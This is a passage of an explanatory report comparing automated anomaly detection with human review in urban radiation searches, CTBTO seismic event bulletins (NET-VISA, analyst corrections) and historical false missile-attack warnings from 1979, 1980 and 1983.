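Neither figure includes nuisance alarms from patients carrying medical isotopes. The simulated test counts an alarm for a medical isotope as a successful detection, although on a real street it would be a nuisance alarm. Software working without human verification has to identify the isotope correctly to distinguish a patient from a threat. Jones and colleagues report only whether each method detected a source, because some of the older methods cannot identify isotopes.

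The benefit of adapting is clearest when the background changes. The researchers trained both NMF versions on data from Washington, DC, and tested them on data from rural New Mexico. The fixed version raised many false alarms. The adaptive one did too at first, but raised fewer after its first refit. During rain at a stationary detector in Chicago, the adaptive version raised far fewer false alarms than the fixed one, whose alarms can continue for hours after the rain stops unless an operator intervenes.

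*Low cost, mobile radiation anomaly detection with deep adversarial auto encoders*, by Sayre, Bjorndahl and colleagues (2026), shows how much detection can fall when false alarms are kept rare. The researchers trained a neural network only on background so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. On simulated city data with deliberately weak sources, it detected 92.5% of highly enriched uranium sources but produced 197 false alarms an hour. When the researchers raised the threshold to allow about one false alarm every two hours, detection fell to 15.7%. For weapons-grade plutonium, it fell from 88.8% to 23.1%.

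The same group carried a small detector around real uranium, plutonium and caesium sources at a ranch in Texas. The network responded to all three at close range. But the team had trained it on background radiation from Dallas, and it raised false alarms at the ranch until they retrained it with local data. The ranch test used the same threshold that had produced 197 false alarms an hour in the simulation. That rate does not apply to the ranch test because the detector was different, but the test still cannot show how well the network detects sources at a low false alarm rate.

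### Learning to ignore a real source

An adaptive program trains itself on measurements that don't set off an alarm, which can include a real source too weak to cross the threshold. If the source's spectrum becomes part of the background patterns, adding the isotope template hardly improves the fit, and the score stays low. The program becomes less sensitive to similar sources without reporting a fault. In the field tests, the program absorbed most of the radium passes into its background, which made later ones even harder to detect.

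Jones and colleagues limit the damage by excluding the data around each alarm from training. The program extends a window backwards and forwards in time from the alarm, adding up the spectra, until the score of the total falls below a second, lower threshold. Excluding the whole window removes the faint beginning and end of a pass, but only if the middle was strong enough to cause an alarm.

They also considered excluding every spectrum with a moderately high score, but decided against it because this could remove genuine background variation, which the model needs to learn. The program cannot distinguish an unusual background from a weak source with certainty using the radiation data alone.

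Another sensor, such as a rain gauge, can give independent evidence that a rise in radon products is real. A designer could also add a calculated source signal to recent spectra after each refit and check that it still causes an alarm. If it did not, the system would report a fault, so a loss of detection would not go unnoticed, at least for the isotopes in the test. Alternatively, a person could review changes to the background model, which would take far less time than reviewing every alarm. The published tests cover passes, a rain event and a change of region, so they do not show how well detection works over months of unreviewed refitting.

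### Finding the right vehicle

The rain data came from PANDAWN, a network that Lawrence Berkeley and Argonne national laboratories built on Chicago's traffic poles. *Networked Sensing for Radiation Detection, Localization, and Tracking* (Cooper, Abgrall and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan for up to 20 nodes. By August 2023 the network had 13, each with a radiation detector, camera, lidar, weather sensors and computers to analyse the data on the spot.

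*Curation and Dissemination of Complex Multi-modal Data Sets for Radiation Detection* (Abgrall, Bandstra and colleagues, 2025) describes the nine months of data from the first campaign. Limited bandwidth and privacy rules prevented continuous video, so each camera recorded for two minutes six times a day. This covered less than 1% of the time, so few radiation alarms would have matching video. The team has since developed a system that starts the camera and lidar when an anomaly appears.

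Software also labels the data, because manual labelling would take too long. If the radiation software misses a source, the data set will list that moment as free of anomalies. A new model trained on those labels could learn the same mistake, and testing the model against the same labels would not reveal it.

Video and lidar are most useful for working out which vehicle caused an alarm. The software tracks each vehicle or pedestrian and calculates the counts that a source on board would have produced at each moment:

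expected counts = [ε × α × e^(−μr) / (4πr²)] × Δt + b

Here r is the distance to the detector, α the source's strength, ε the detector's effective area, μ the absorption along the way, Δt the length of the time step and b the background. The software adjusts α and b to best fit the measured counts. A car that was closest to the detector when the counts peaked will fit well, unlike a parked car.

Marshall, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Mobile Object Tracking in Panoramic Video and LiDAR for Radiological Source-Object Attribution*, tested whether tracking nearby objects could identify which one carried a radioactive source. They put a real caesium source in the boot of a moving car and drove a detector vehicle past it at a mock city junction, with pedestrians, two parked cars and another car following the source. Lidar tracking identified the right car in all 42 trials (19 at 10 miles per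 hour and 23 at 20), and video tracking did so in 38.

According to the researchers, an operator watching the data could have resolved three of the four video failures, which would raise the success rate from 90% to 98%. That increase roughly indicates how much human review would help here, but it is based on the researchers' own reading of the plots, and they did not test operators under time pressure.

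These results relied on a map that the vehicle built from its lidar and motion sensors. When the team used satellite and inertial positioning instead, video identified the right car in only 10 of 23 trials at the higher speed, while lidar did so in 22. Trees blocked some of the satellite signals. Noisy positions hurt video more because the software estimates distance from an object's apparent size, whereas lidar measures it directly.

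Knowing the car's path can also improve detection, because the software can add up only the counts recorded while the car is near. In the slower video trials, this gave the highest anomaly score in 10 of 19 cases, and a fixed time window did best in the other nine. The greater benefit is that responders know which car to stop. The software can also show roughly where in the car the source is, and in these trials it correctly placed the source in the rear, but responders still cannot use it to determine whether the driver is a patient or a smuggler.

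Dreyer's *Nuclear Analytics* lists useful facts that non-radiation sensors can supply, such as a vehicle's size, mass and speed. This Lawrence Livermore project produced a testbed and data sets for studying combinations of sensor data, but Dreyer reports no detection rates.

### Simulated networks in Chicago

A car whose radiation is too faint for one detector may still be detectable if it passes several. Combining the passes only helps if the software has the time the car was at each detector. Suppose the car passes three detectors, each pass gives 25 source counts and 100 background counts, and the alarm threshold is an SNR of 2.5. If the software has only the typical driving time between detectors, it must search a period that is, in this example, ten times as long at the second and third. With cameras, the software can discard the moments when no similar car was in view.

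| Data combined (invented example) | Source counts | Background counts | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 25 | 100 | 2.2 |
| Three passes, exact times known | 75 | 300 | 3.9 |
| Three passes, driving times only | 75 | 2,100 | 1.6 |
| Driving times plus a filter that removes half the extra periods | 75 | 1,100 | 2.2 |
| Driving times plus a filter that removes 80% of them | 75 | 500 | 3.1 |

Combining detections using driving times alone gives a worse result than a single pass. Cooper and colleagues found this in some of their simulations, where fusion guided only by traffic data did worse than leaving the detectors unconnected. Rofors and colleagues found that matching the car's colour removes about half the unrelated background, and that also matching its make improves the result considerably. Reading number plates would be more precise still, but the network could then be used to track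 every driver.

Rofors and colleagues simulated networks of 1 to 200 detectors in a 6-by-6-kilometre area of central Chicago. They also simulated 9,000 cars, each carrying a caesium-137 source along a route typical of ride-hailing trips. They added the signals from these sources to background spectra from a year of NOVArray measurements, and allowed the whole network one false alarm every eight hours.

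One study compared two detector layouts, one spread out so that as many routes as possible passed at least one detector, and the other concentrated at busy junctions so that cars passed more of them. With 200 detectors, the spread-out layout covered every route, while the concentrated one missed about 20%, and software cannot detect cars on those routes because they pass no detector.

A spread-out network of 100 detectors caught nearly all the cars carrying 100-microcurie sources, whether or not the software combined the detectors' data. In the concentrated layout, detectors working separately caught 76% of these cars, and the best method of combining data caught about 85%. For 5-microcurie sources, detectors working separately caught none in either layout, while combining data caught up to 35% in the concentrated one. If a detector loses its link, it can still raise alarms alone, but the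 network loses much of its ability to catch these weaker sources.

The 35% is probably optimistic. The method searches for the combination of readings with the highest SNR, and the simulation gave it the exact number of counts that came from the source. A real program would have only the total. Trying more combinations also raises the chance that one will look like a source by coincidence, so a real program would need a higher threshold. The simulation also left out changes in background caused by rain, and the researchers note that a real threat might not follow ordinary traffic.

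Nuclear medicine patients would cause a larger problem than false alarms for a network without a human reviewer. One false alarm every eight hours is three a day, but 100 sensors with NOVArray's anomaly rate would produce about 700 anomalies a day. The higher thresholds that a large network needs would remove some of the faintest anomalies, but many patients give a strong signal.

### A short list for a person

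The Remote Sensing Laboratory searches for radiation sources as part of the Nevada National Security Sites (NNSS), which do nuclear security work for the US Department of Energy. In *Threat determination for radiation detection from the Remote Sensing Laboratory*, Ford, Hague and colleagues (2019) explain that searches before and during major public events depend on trained staff to carry detectors and judge alarms. The laboratory's proposed system would reduce this dependence with a large network of fixed sensors, whose neural networks would filter out harmless sources and give a specialist a short list of possible threats. One specialist could then monitor far more sensors.

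The researchers' first tests were small. In one, a network trained on simulated spectra identified real cesium, cobalt and barium sources "surprisingly" well, in their words, although its training data contained no background radiation. In another, a simple linear model recognised fewer than 20% of spectra from a stand-in for an industrial gauge, while a network with one extra layer recognised nearly all of them. But a stolen gauge has the same spectrum as one on its way to a building site, so someone has to check who has it and why to tell them apart.

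NOVArray provides a larger test of such a filter. Two analysts reviewed 7,967 anomalies from the first 30 days, and the team used 3,555 of them to train models that labelled the rest. The best individual models chose the right label about 80% of the time in tests with equal numbers of each class. Hoteling and colleagues then combined four models and drove real sources past the sensors to check the result.

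The combined model labelled technetium and iodine sources well but had some trouble with very weak caesium. It had no label for cobalt-60, because the analysts had found none in the first month, so it mislabelled every cobalt-60 source, most often as rain. A filter that discarded rain would have removed most of these real sources from the specialist's list. With an "unknown" label, they could have gone to a person instead, provided that the model detected that they were unfamiliar.

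The model's confidence is a poor guide for filtering because the researchers had not calibrated its probabilities, and it assigned 55% of anomalies a probability of exactly 1.00. Discarding everything with a probability above 0.95 would leave about a third of the anomalies, or 44 a day for 19 sensors. Discarding all anomalies with the four common labels would leave about 19 a day, but one of those labels is caesium-137, which Rofors and colleagues name as a possible dirty-bomb ingredient. A filter designed to avoid missing such a threat would have to keep the caesium alarms, leaving more than 19 a day.

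The time of day can also help identify a source. NOVArray's detections of industrial sources peaked twice a day, probably as workers drove to and from building sites, while detections of most medical sources peaked just after noon. Cooper and colleagues describe software that uses hospital locations, construction permits and traffic to predict how often harmless sources will appear. Such predictions could help a specialist rank alarms, but a source that appears at a usual time is not necessarily harmless.

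More recent work in Nevada tries to find weak sources by combining data from many sensors, times and places. NNSS's *Carson Schuetze Revitalizes Nuclear Search with Machine Learning* describes the project's first year, fiscal year 2025. The team built a simulated data set from measurements linked to Super Bowl 58 and compared its methods with NSCRAD. The best method improved "detectability" by over 256% without raising the false alarm rate. NNSS does not define the measure. If it means detection probability, NSCRAD must have detected fewer than 28% of the simulated sources, because a 256% improvement on a higher rate would exceed 100%.

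The team has also tested a source-classifying neural network on one simulated and one real data set. For fiscal year 2026, the team planned field tests and a real-time version of the combined analysis that would use earlier passes at the same location as context. The first-year version worked only on recorded data, so any alarm would have come after the search ended.

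## Automatic and analyst-reviewed bulletins of nuclear test monitoring

Analysts who look for nuclear tests take two days or more, whereas a street search has seconds to react. The analysts work in Vienna for the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its International Data Centre issues lists of seismic and acoustic events before any analyst has checked them, then a corrected list after review. Comparing the unchecked and corrected lists shows what human verification changes for each event. The other cases rarely allow this comparison.

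The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is not yet in force, because all 44 states on a fixed list must ratify it first. The centre therefore operates provisionally. It sends its data and bulletins to governments and leaves them to judge whether a state has broken the treaty. An "alarm" here is an entry in a list of events. Nearly all entries are earthquakes, which count as nuisance alarms.

### The monitoring network

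CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 certified stations in the International Monitoring System at the end of 2025, out of 321 planned.

| Station type | Certified | Planned | What the stations record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 45 | 50 | Ground motion, sent continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic | 110 | 120 | Ground motion, sent on request |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
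| Infrasound | 54 | 60 | Very low-frequency sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 73 | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |

The first four types can locate a release of energy. Radionuclide stations detect material that only a nuclear process produces, but radioactive xenon is always present in the air in varying amounts, so a xenon detection does not prove a test took place. The bulletins compared here use only the seismic and acoustic stations.

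According to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System*, each station adds a digital signature to its data, and its equipment enclosures have tamper detectors. A valid signature shows that nobody altered the data on the way to Vienna, but not that the sensor was working properly.

### From a signal to the reviewed bulletin

The fastest waves that a small explosion sends through the Earth, called P waves, take about ten minutes to reach a seismic station 6,700 kilometres away. Software in Vienna compares the average signal over the last few seconds with the average over a longer period, and records a detection when the ratio passes a threshold. It also measures the wave's arrival time, strength, direction and slowness. Slowness is the inverse of the speed at which the wave crosses the station, and roughly indicates how far the wave has travelled.

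The next step is association, which means working out which detections at different stations came from the same event. The data centre has used the Global Association program for this since 2001. The program divides the Earth into cells and searches for combinations of detections that an event in each cell could have produced. Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, point out that this kind of association ignores stations that detected nothing. With a sparse global network, it can join unrelated detections into an event that never happened.

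Ali, Qorbani and colleagues describe the timetable for the automatic event lists in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*. The first list, SEL1, appears about one hour after the signals and uses the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. Software then requests data matching the SEL1 events from auxiliary stations. The second list, SEL2, follows at four hours and adds those data and the infrasound detections, which arrive late because sound travels slowly through air. The third, SEL3, comes at six hours. An event missing from the early lists may never prompt a request for auxiliary data, which can make later lists more likely to miss it too.

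Analysts start from SEL3. According to Graham and Le Bras, the analysts make a first pass through the automatic events, scan for missed ones, and then do a review and a quality check. The Reviewed Event Bulletin comes out 48 hours or more after the signals are recorded. It contains only events with enough evidence, including detections at three or more primary stations. Weaker events that analysts accept stay in a longer list, the Late Event Bulletin. Ali and Alamneh report in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes to the International Data Centre Seismic* that analysts accepted 1,019,870 events from 2000 to 2024, of which 815,005 qualified for the reviewed bulletin.

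### What analysts discard, correct and add

Analysts discard roughly a third of the events in SEL3. Between January 2018 and April 2021, SEL3 contained 195,941 events and the Late Event Bulletin 160,470. *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 20% of the events in the Late Event Bulletin were not in SEL3. If that share applies to this period, analysts kept about 128,000 automatic events and discarded 68,000, or 35%. Some of those 68,000 were duplicates, because the software sometimes splits one earthquake into two events.

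Other published figures are higher because they measure different things. Cohen and colleagues found no match in the late bulletin for 58% of 587,407 events from SEL1, but SEL1 is the earliest and least reliable list. About 56% of SEL3 events had no match in the Reviewed Event Bulletin in 2018–2019, but these include real events that analysts accepted but that were too weak to qualify for that bulletin.

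Analysts make many changes to the automatic events they keep. Alamneh, Qorbani Chegeni and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the impact of interactive analysis on Primary Array Seismic stations*, counted the changes analysts made in 2023 to the wave arrivals behind SEL3 events. Analysts corrected the time of 115,695 arrivals (41.8%), the wave type of 117,034 (32.8%) and the direction or slowness of 79,835 (28.8%). They also added 73,937 arrivals (20.7%) and removed 30,603 (14.2%). These percentages do not show what share of events analysts corrected, because they have different bases (the counts imply totals between about 216,000 and 357,000) and one arrival can need several corrections.

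According to Ali and Alamneh, analysts add 17–21% of events by scanning. Most of these events are below magnitude 4.0 and have fewer than eight usable arrivals.

Analysts here also search the recordings for events that the software did not list, whereas the reviewer in the opening example saw only alarms and could therefore only remove detections. If the 20% figure is right, SEL3 contains only about 80% of the events that analysts eventually accept. Publishing it without review would lose the other fifth and keep tens of thousands of false events. Other software finds part of that fifth, though, because analysts scan with programs that suggest where a missed event might be.

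Analyst review was not needed to detect the few known nuclear tests. CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* notes that the network detected all six tests that North Korea has declared, and Global Association had listed them before analysts reviewed the data. Six detections out of six show only that the detection probability is at least about 61%, at 95% confidence. The weakest of the six had a magnitude of 4.1, so they also provide no evidence about the smaller events that analysts most often add.

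### How NET-VISA builds events

NET-VISA, the program meant to replace Global Association, treats association as a probability problem. Its generative model describes how events produce detections. Each event has a location and magnitude, and each station detects it with a probability that depends on magnitude and distance. The measured arrival times, directions and slownesses scatter around their predicted values. Stations also produce false detections, and some detections are the trailing vibrations of an earlier wave. The program searches for the set of events that best explains everything the stations recorded.

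To judge one event, it multiplies the event's probability before any measurements (its prior) by the likelihood ratio of what the stations recorded. Leaving out the trailing vibrations, the logarithm of the result is:

score = ln P(event here) + sum, over detecting stations, of ln(πₛ × gₛ / fₛ) + sum, over silent stations, of ln(1 − πₛ)

Here πₛ is the chance that station s would detect such an event, gₛ is the probability of the station's measurements if they came from the event, and fₛ is the probability of those measurements if they were a false detection.

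Global Association lacks the last sum. In an invented example, three stations detect something, and each detection is 20 times as likely if the event happened as if it didn't, which gives a factor of 8,000. Three other stations each had a 90% chance of detecting the event but did not, which multiplies the result by 0.1³, or 0.001. If the prior probability of an event there is 0.01, the final ratio is 0.08 and the program drops the event. If the program ignored the three stations that detected nothing, the ratio would be 80 and it would keep the event.

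The lack of a detection at a station is evidence against an event only if the station was working. A station can also report nothing because it has stopped transmitting, as some Russian radionuclide stations did in 2019. If the software counted a broken seismic station as working, it would treat the missing detection as evidence against a real event and could drop the event without any fault message.

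The program cannot test every possible set of events, so it improves a rough first guess. It treats each detection as a P wave and creates a candidate event that could explain it. It then moves detections between events and tries 100 random changes to each event's location, depth, time and magnitude, keeping the best. It deletes events that are less probable than no event, then repeats the cycle. The 2017 paper *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* calls this a hill-climbing search. Such a search can stop at a set of events that no small change improves, even if a very different set would be better.

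The prior, P(event here), raised a question during testing because it comes mostly from a map of past earthquakes, and a state could test a weapon where earthquakes are rare. The developers therefore gave every place on Earth some probability. North Korea's third test, in 2013, had a total score of 821.5 after losing only 12.7 for its unusual location. But the location part of the score ranged from −4.4 to −23.8 across that year's events. Each detection adds about 3 in the invented example, so an event in the least familiar place would need six or seven more detections than one in the most familiar place. This difference hardly matters for a strong event but could eliminate a weak one.

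NET-VISA learns the other probabilities from the analysts' own bulletin. For years it relearned them every week from the last 60 days of reviewed events, a period the team chose because it gave the lowest weighted error when a false event counted a tenth as much as a missed one. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei et al., 2025) describes a version that learns from five to ten years of data and keeps the resulting probabilities for a year or longer. This makes the lists more consistent, but the program will be slower to adjust when a station changes. In both versions, analysts supply the corrections. If they stopped reviewing, the program would have to keep its old probabilities or learn from its own uncorrected errors, much as the adaptive program in the city tests absorbed weak radium sources into its background.

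### NET-VISA against the older software

The data centre ran both programs on the same detections from July 2018 to July 2019 and compared their lists with the Reviewed Event Bulletin.

| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed events found | 69.8% | 86.4% |
| Reviewed events missed | 30.2% | 13.6% |
| Automatic events with no match in the reviewed bulletin | 55.9% | 52.5% |

NET-VISA cut missed events by 55%, close to the 60% that *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports for an earlier comparison. Global Association's 30% is higher than the 20% given above because the two studies used different bulletins and different rules for matching events. The share of false events fell much less. Because NET-VISA's list was about 16% longer, it produced about 61 unmatched events for every 56 from Global Association. Analysts would have slightly more events to discard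 but far fewer to find themselves.

NET-VISA was also somewhat weaker on events more than 300 kilometres deep, which it tended to place too near the surface. For treaty monitoring, this is safer than the opposite error, because nuclear tests are shallow and placing one too deep would make it look like a natural event.

Since January 2018, analysts have reviewed the extra events NET-VISA suggests after they finish reviewing SEL3. Ali and colleagues compared 1,200 days after this change with two earlier periods of the same length. The late bulletin grew by 4.6%, or about seven events a day, and the number of events found by scanning rose by 17.9%. The automatic list shrank slightly over the same years, so a general rise in earthquakes is an unlikely explanation.

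In 2025, Working Group B, where member states settle technical questions, approved NET-VISA's list as the new starting point for analysts, who still review every event. CTBTO calls this a major advance in automated detection. The approval came about 16 years after the first research proposal.

### Filtering the automatic list

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a classifier could remove false events before analysts see them. Like NET-VISA, the classifier checks whether the pattern of stations with and without detections fits the supposed event. They trained it on events from October 2013 to October 2022 and tested it on 61,658 events from the following year. They compared versions of the classifier by how many false events each rejected while keeping 95% of the valid ones.

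A simple model that used only depth, magnitude and station counts rejected 30% of false events. Adding scores for how well the detections, non-detections and measurements fitted the event raised this to 59%. A collection of decision trees that also used the raw pattern of stations performed best, rejecting 72%. The researchers prefer the 59% version for screening because analysts can see why it rejected an event. They also kept location out of the final decision so that the filter could not learn to reject events because they came from a particular region.

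If the test year had the same share of valid events as the full data set, the best version of the classifier would have removed about 25,800 false events and 1,300 valid ones. Three or four real events would have been lost every day, and about three in ten of the remaining events would still have been false. The classifier would be useful for ordering the analysts' work, because they could leave the doubtful events until last, but if it replaced them, real events would be lost without anyone noticing. It is still a research result, and the data centre does not use it in its operations.

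### Events that both miss

All these rates treat the analysts' bulletin as the truth, so an event that both the software and the analysts overlook does not count as missed, and a real event that only the software finds counts as false. Bondár, Arora and Le Bras add in *NET-VISA* that the bulletin is biased towards SEL3, since analysts build it from that list. Since 2018 analysts have also seen NET-VISA's suggestions, which probably biases later comparisons in NET-VISA's favour.

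In a small trial, two analysts re-examined three days of data with 116 NET-VISA events that were missing from the analysts' finished bulletin. They accepted 42 as real, and six of those were strong enough for the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Over a third of the events that would have counted as false in a comparison with the finished bulletin were therefore genuine, at least in the judgement of the same kind of reviewer who had produced it.

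Independent catalogues give a stronger check. The International Seismological Centre publishes a set of "ground-truth" events that it can locate to within 5 kilometres. Of the 2013 events, 93 appeared in SEL3, NET-VISA's list and the analysts' bulletin. Another 93 appeared only in NET-VISA's list, 20 appeared in NET-VISA's list and the bulletin but not in SEL3, and eight appeared only in the bulletin. On this evidence, NET-VISA alone found more real events than the reviewed process did. However, the test does not count false events. Locating events this precisely usually takes a dense local network, so the result may not hold for oceans and remote regions.

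Bondár and colleagues used a catalogue from the US National Earthquake Information Center instead. It is independent of the Vienna bulletins, but it starts at a higher magnitude, so it cannot be used to test detection of the small events that analysts and software are most likely to miss.

Researchers can also estimate the number of missing events without a second catalogue. In most regions, earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude. A bulletin that lists 100 events above magnitude 4 should therefore list about 1,000 above magnitude 3. If it lists only 400, about 600 are missing. *Low-magnitude seismic activity between the Kamchatka July 20 and July 29, 2025* (2026) applies this reasoning off Russia's Pacific coast and finds the reviewed bulletin complete only down to magnitude 3.8–4.2 for shallow events.

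The same study recovers many of the missing events with waveform cross-correlation, which slides the recording of a past event along new data and looks for a match. This can reveal signals that are too weak for the ordinary detector and so never reach NET-VISA. A follow-up, *Recovery of low-magnitude seismic events before the July 29, 2025, Kamchatka megathrust* (2026), explains that, to guard against false events, the method's list must reproduce almost all the reviewed events in an area before its new ones count as credible. The analysts' bulletin is thus still the standard for a method meant to go beyond it. Cross-correlation also needs a recording of an earlier event nearby, so it is of little use where nothing has happened before. The data centre is preparing its own cross-correlation software for states that request a closer analysis of a particular event.

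A recent dispute shows why the missing events matter. Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, claimed that a secret nuclear test took place at China's Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO's secretariat reported no seismic event consistent with a nuclear explosion on that date. There may have been no test, a test too weak for the network to detect, or a test that the network recorded but both the software and the analysts overlooked. Re-examining the recordings with more sensitive methods could reveal an overlooked event, but finding nothing would not rule out a test below the network's detection threshold.

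## Missile attack warning and its false alarms

Officers who watch for a nuclear attack have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real, while analysts in Vienna can spend two days on a doubtful earthquake. A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast takes much less. False warnings in 1979, 1980 and 1983 all ended without a launch, and in each case the people on duty could compare the alarm with evidence from another source.

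### Satellites, radars and the time left

Infrared satellites give the first sign of an attack by detecting the heat of the rocket motors. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), explains that the system compares this heat with the recorded signatures of earlier Soviet missiles. Ground radars detect the missile itself minutes later, once it rises above their horizon, and track its path.

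"Dual phenomenology" means confirming a warning with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. Sunlight that looks like a rocket plume to a satellite does not produce a radar echo, and space debris that looks like a missile on radar has no burning motor for the satellite to detect. The two sensors are unlikely to give false alarms at the same time, unless they share a computer or data link that fails.

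Two sensors can both correctly detect a launch without showing its purpose. In March 1980, Soviet submarine forces launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands during an exercise, and the early path of one was consistent with an impact in the United States. Because the missiles were real, a second sensor would have confirmed the launch but not shown that it was part of an exercise.

Requiring sensors to agree also lowers the probability of detection, as in the earlier two-sensor example. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes this problem in the satellites that watch for nuclear explosions, where ground software may require several sensors to agree before it issues a report. Insiders call this problem "the silent sensor syndrome".

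Waiting for a second sensor also takes time. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), early satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning of a long-range missile and the northern radars about 15, so waiting for radar confirmation used up 10 to 15 minutes. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) puts the launch sequence for a counterstrike at five minutes or more. That leaves at most ten minutes after radar confirmation to review the evidence, reach the president and get a decision. For missiles launched from submarines, an older radar system gave only three to seven minutes of warning.

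In 1980, US officers reviewed warnings in three stages. Duty officers at four command posts first held a "missile display conference". If the threat seemed possible, senior commanders joined a "threat assessment conference". The last stage, a "missile attack conference", would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine display conferences in the 18 months to June 1980 and another 147 about possible threats to North America, or about seven a day in total. Most were nuisance alarms or followed changes to the sensors. Only four warnings led to a threat assessment conference, and none was an attack.

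One of the four false alarms came from a single radar in Oregon, which mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile on 3 October 1979. That radar's detection was enough to prompt a four a.m. call to William Odom, a White House military aide. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that a US alert now requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems.

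### Simulated missiles in 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning command, showed a mass Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

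The missiles came from software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers. Its output somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. Press reports blamed a technician for loading the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion.

Officers then checked the sensors. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data had not confirmed any missiles. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, writes in his memoir that Odom telephoned the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who was a minute away from calling the president when the all-clear came. Gates writes that the reported attack was first 250 missiles and then 2,200, but the National Security Archive says the screens showed 1,400.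 Documents released in 2020 reportedly cast doubt on whether the call to Brzezinski took place.

Whether automatic fusion would have caught the error depends on where its data came from. A fusion program inside NORAD's computer would have received the simulated attack as input. Good training software gives each simulated sensor the readings a real attack would produce, so the program would have found several sources in close agreement. A program connected directly to the satellites and radars would have found no sign of an attack and rejected the warning.

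GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes the failure as preventable. NORAD built a separate site for developing and testing software, to keep test data off the machines that handle live warnings. Labelling the data would add another safeguard. A 2011 US military instruction tells operators to begin a practice voice report with "exercise, exercise, exercise", and fusion software could similarly reject any message marked as simulated, though the label must stay attached all the way to the display.

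### A failed chip in 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Meanwhile, the command's duty controller sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched ones. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the numbers differed between command posts.

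The sensor check was possible because the satellites and coastal radars sent their data directly to all four command posts. The false missiles appeared only on the separate circuit that carried NORAD's processed results. NORAD tested that circuit constantly by sending filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

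Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault and produced another false attack warning. Some bomber crews started their engines again. GAO lists the incident as a threat assessment conference, but a White House memo written that afternoon, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places it below that level.

A fusion program at the receiving end could easily have caught this error by comparing NORAD's circuit with the direct sensor data and reporting a fault when they disagreed. The same program at NORAD would have missed it, because the computers there produced correct results and the chip corrupted them on the way out. The receiving program would also have to be designed to account for NORAD's results coming from the same sensors as the direct data. Otherwise, it would count the same evidence twice whenever they agreed.

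NORAD made its repairs without machine learning. It removed the missile counts from the filler message and installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts. It also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from the message and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the message has changed. A 16-bit check, for example, would miss about one random corruption in 65,000. At the Strategic Air Command, new instructions required the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct data before alerting the crews.

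Officials disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and starting engines is reversible. GAO testified in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Defense Secretary Harold Brown expected more false alerts but assured President Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable action. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, thought this too optimistic. Officers might have reacted more strongly if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the fault, or if relations had been worse. During such a test, the sensors would have detected real missiles, making the most useful of the three checks ambiguous.

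The senators also raised the opposite danger. They noticed an "air of confusion" after the officers had dismissed the data, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that followed a false one. Automatic fusion would have a similar weakness if it ignored a faulty circuit and nobody restored the circuit.

### Sunlight on clouds in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Investigators later concluded that the system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket plumes.

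Petrov explained his reasoning to David Hoffman of *The Washington Post* in 1999. He doubted that anyone would start a war with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. He told the BBC in 2013 that he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even.

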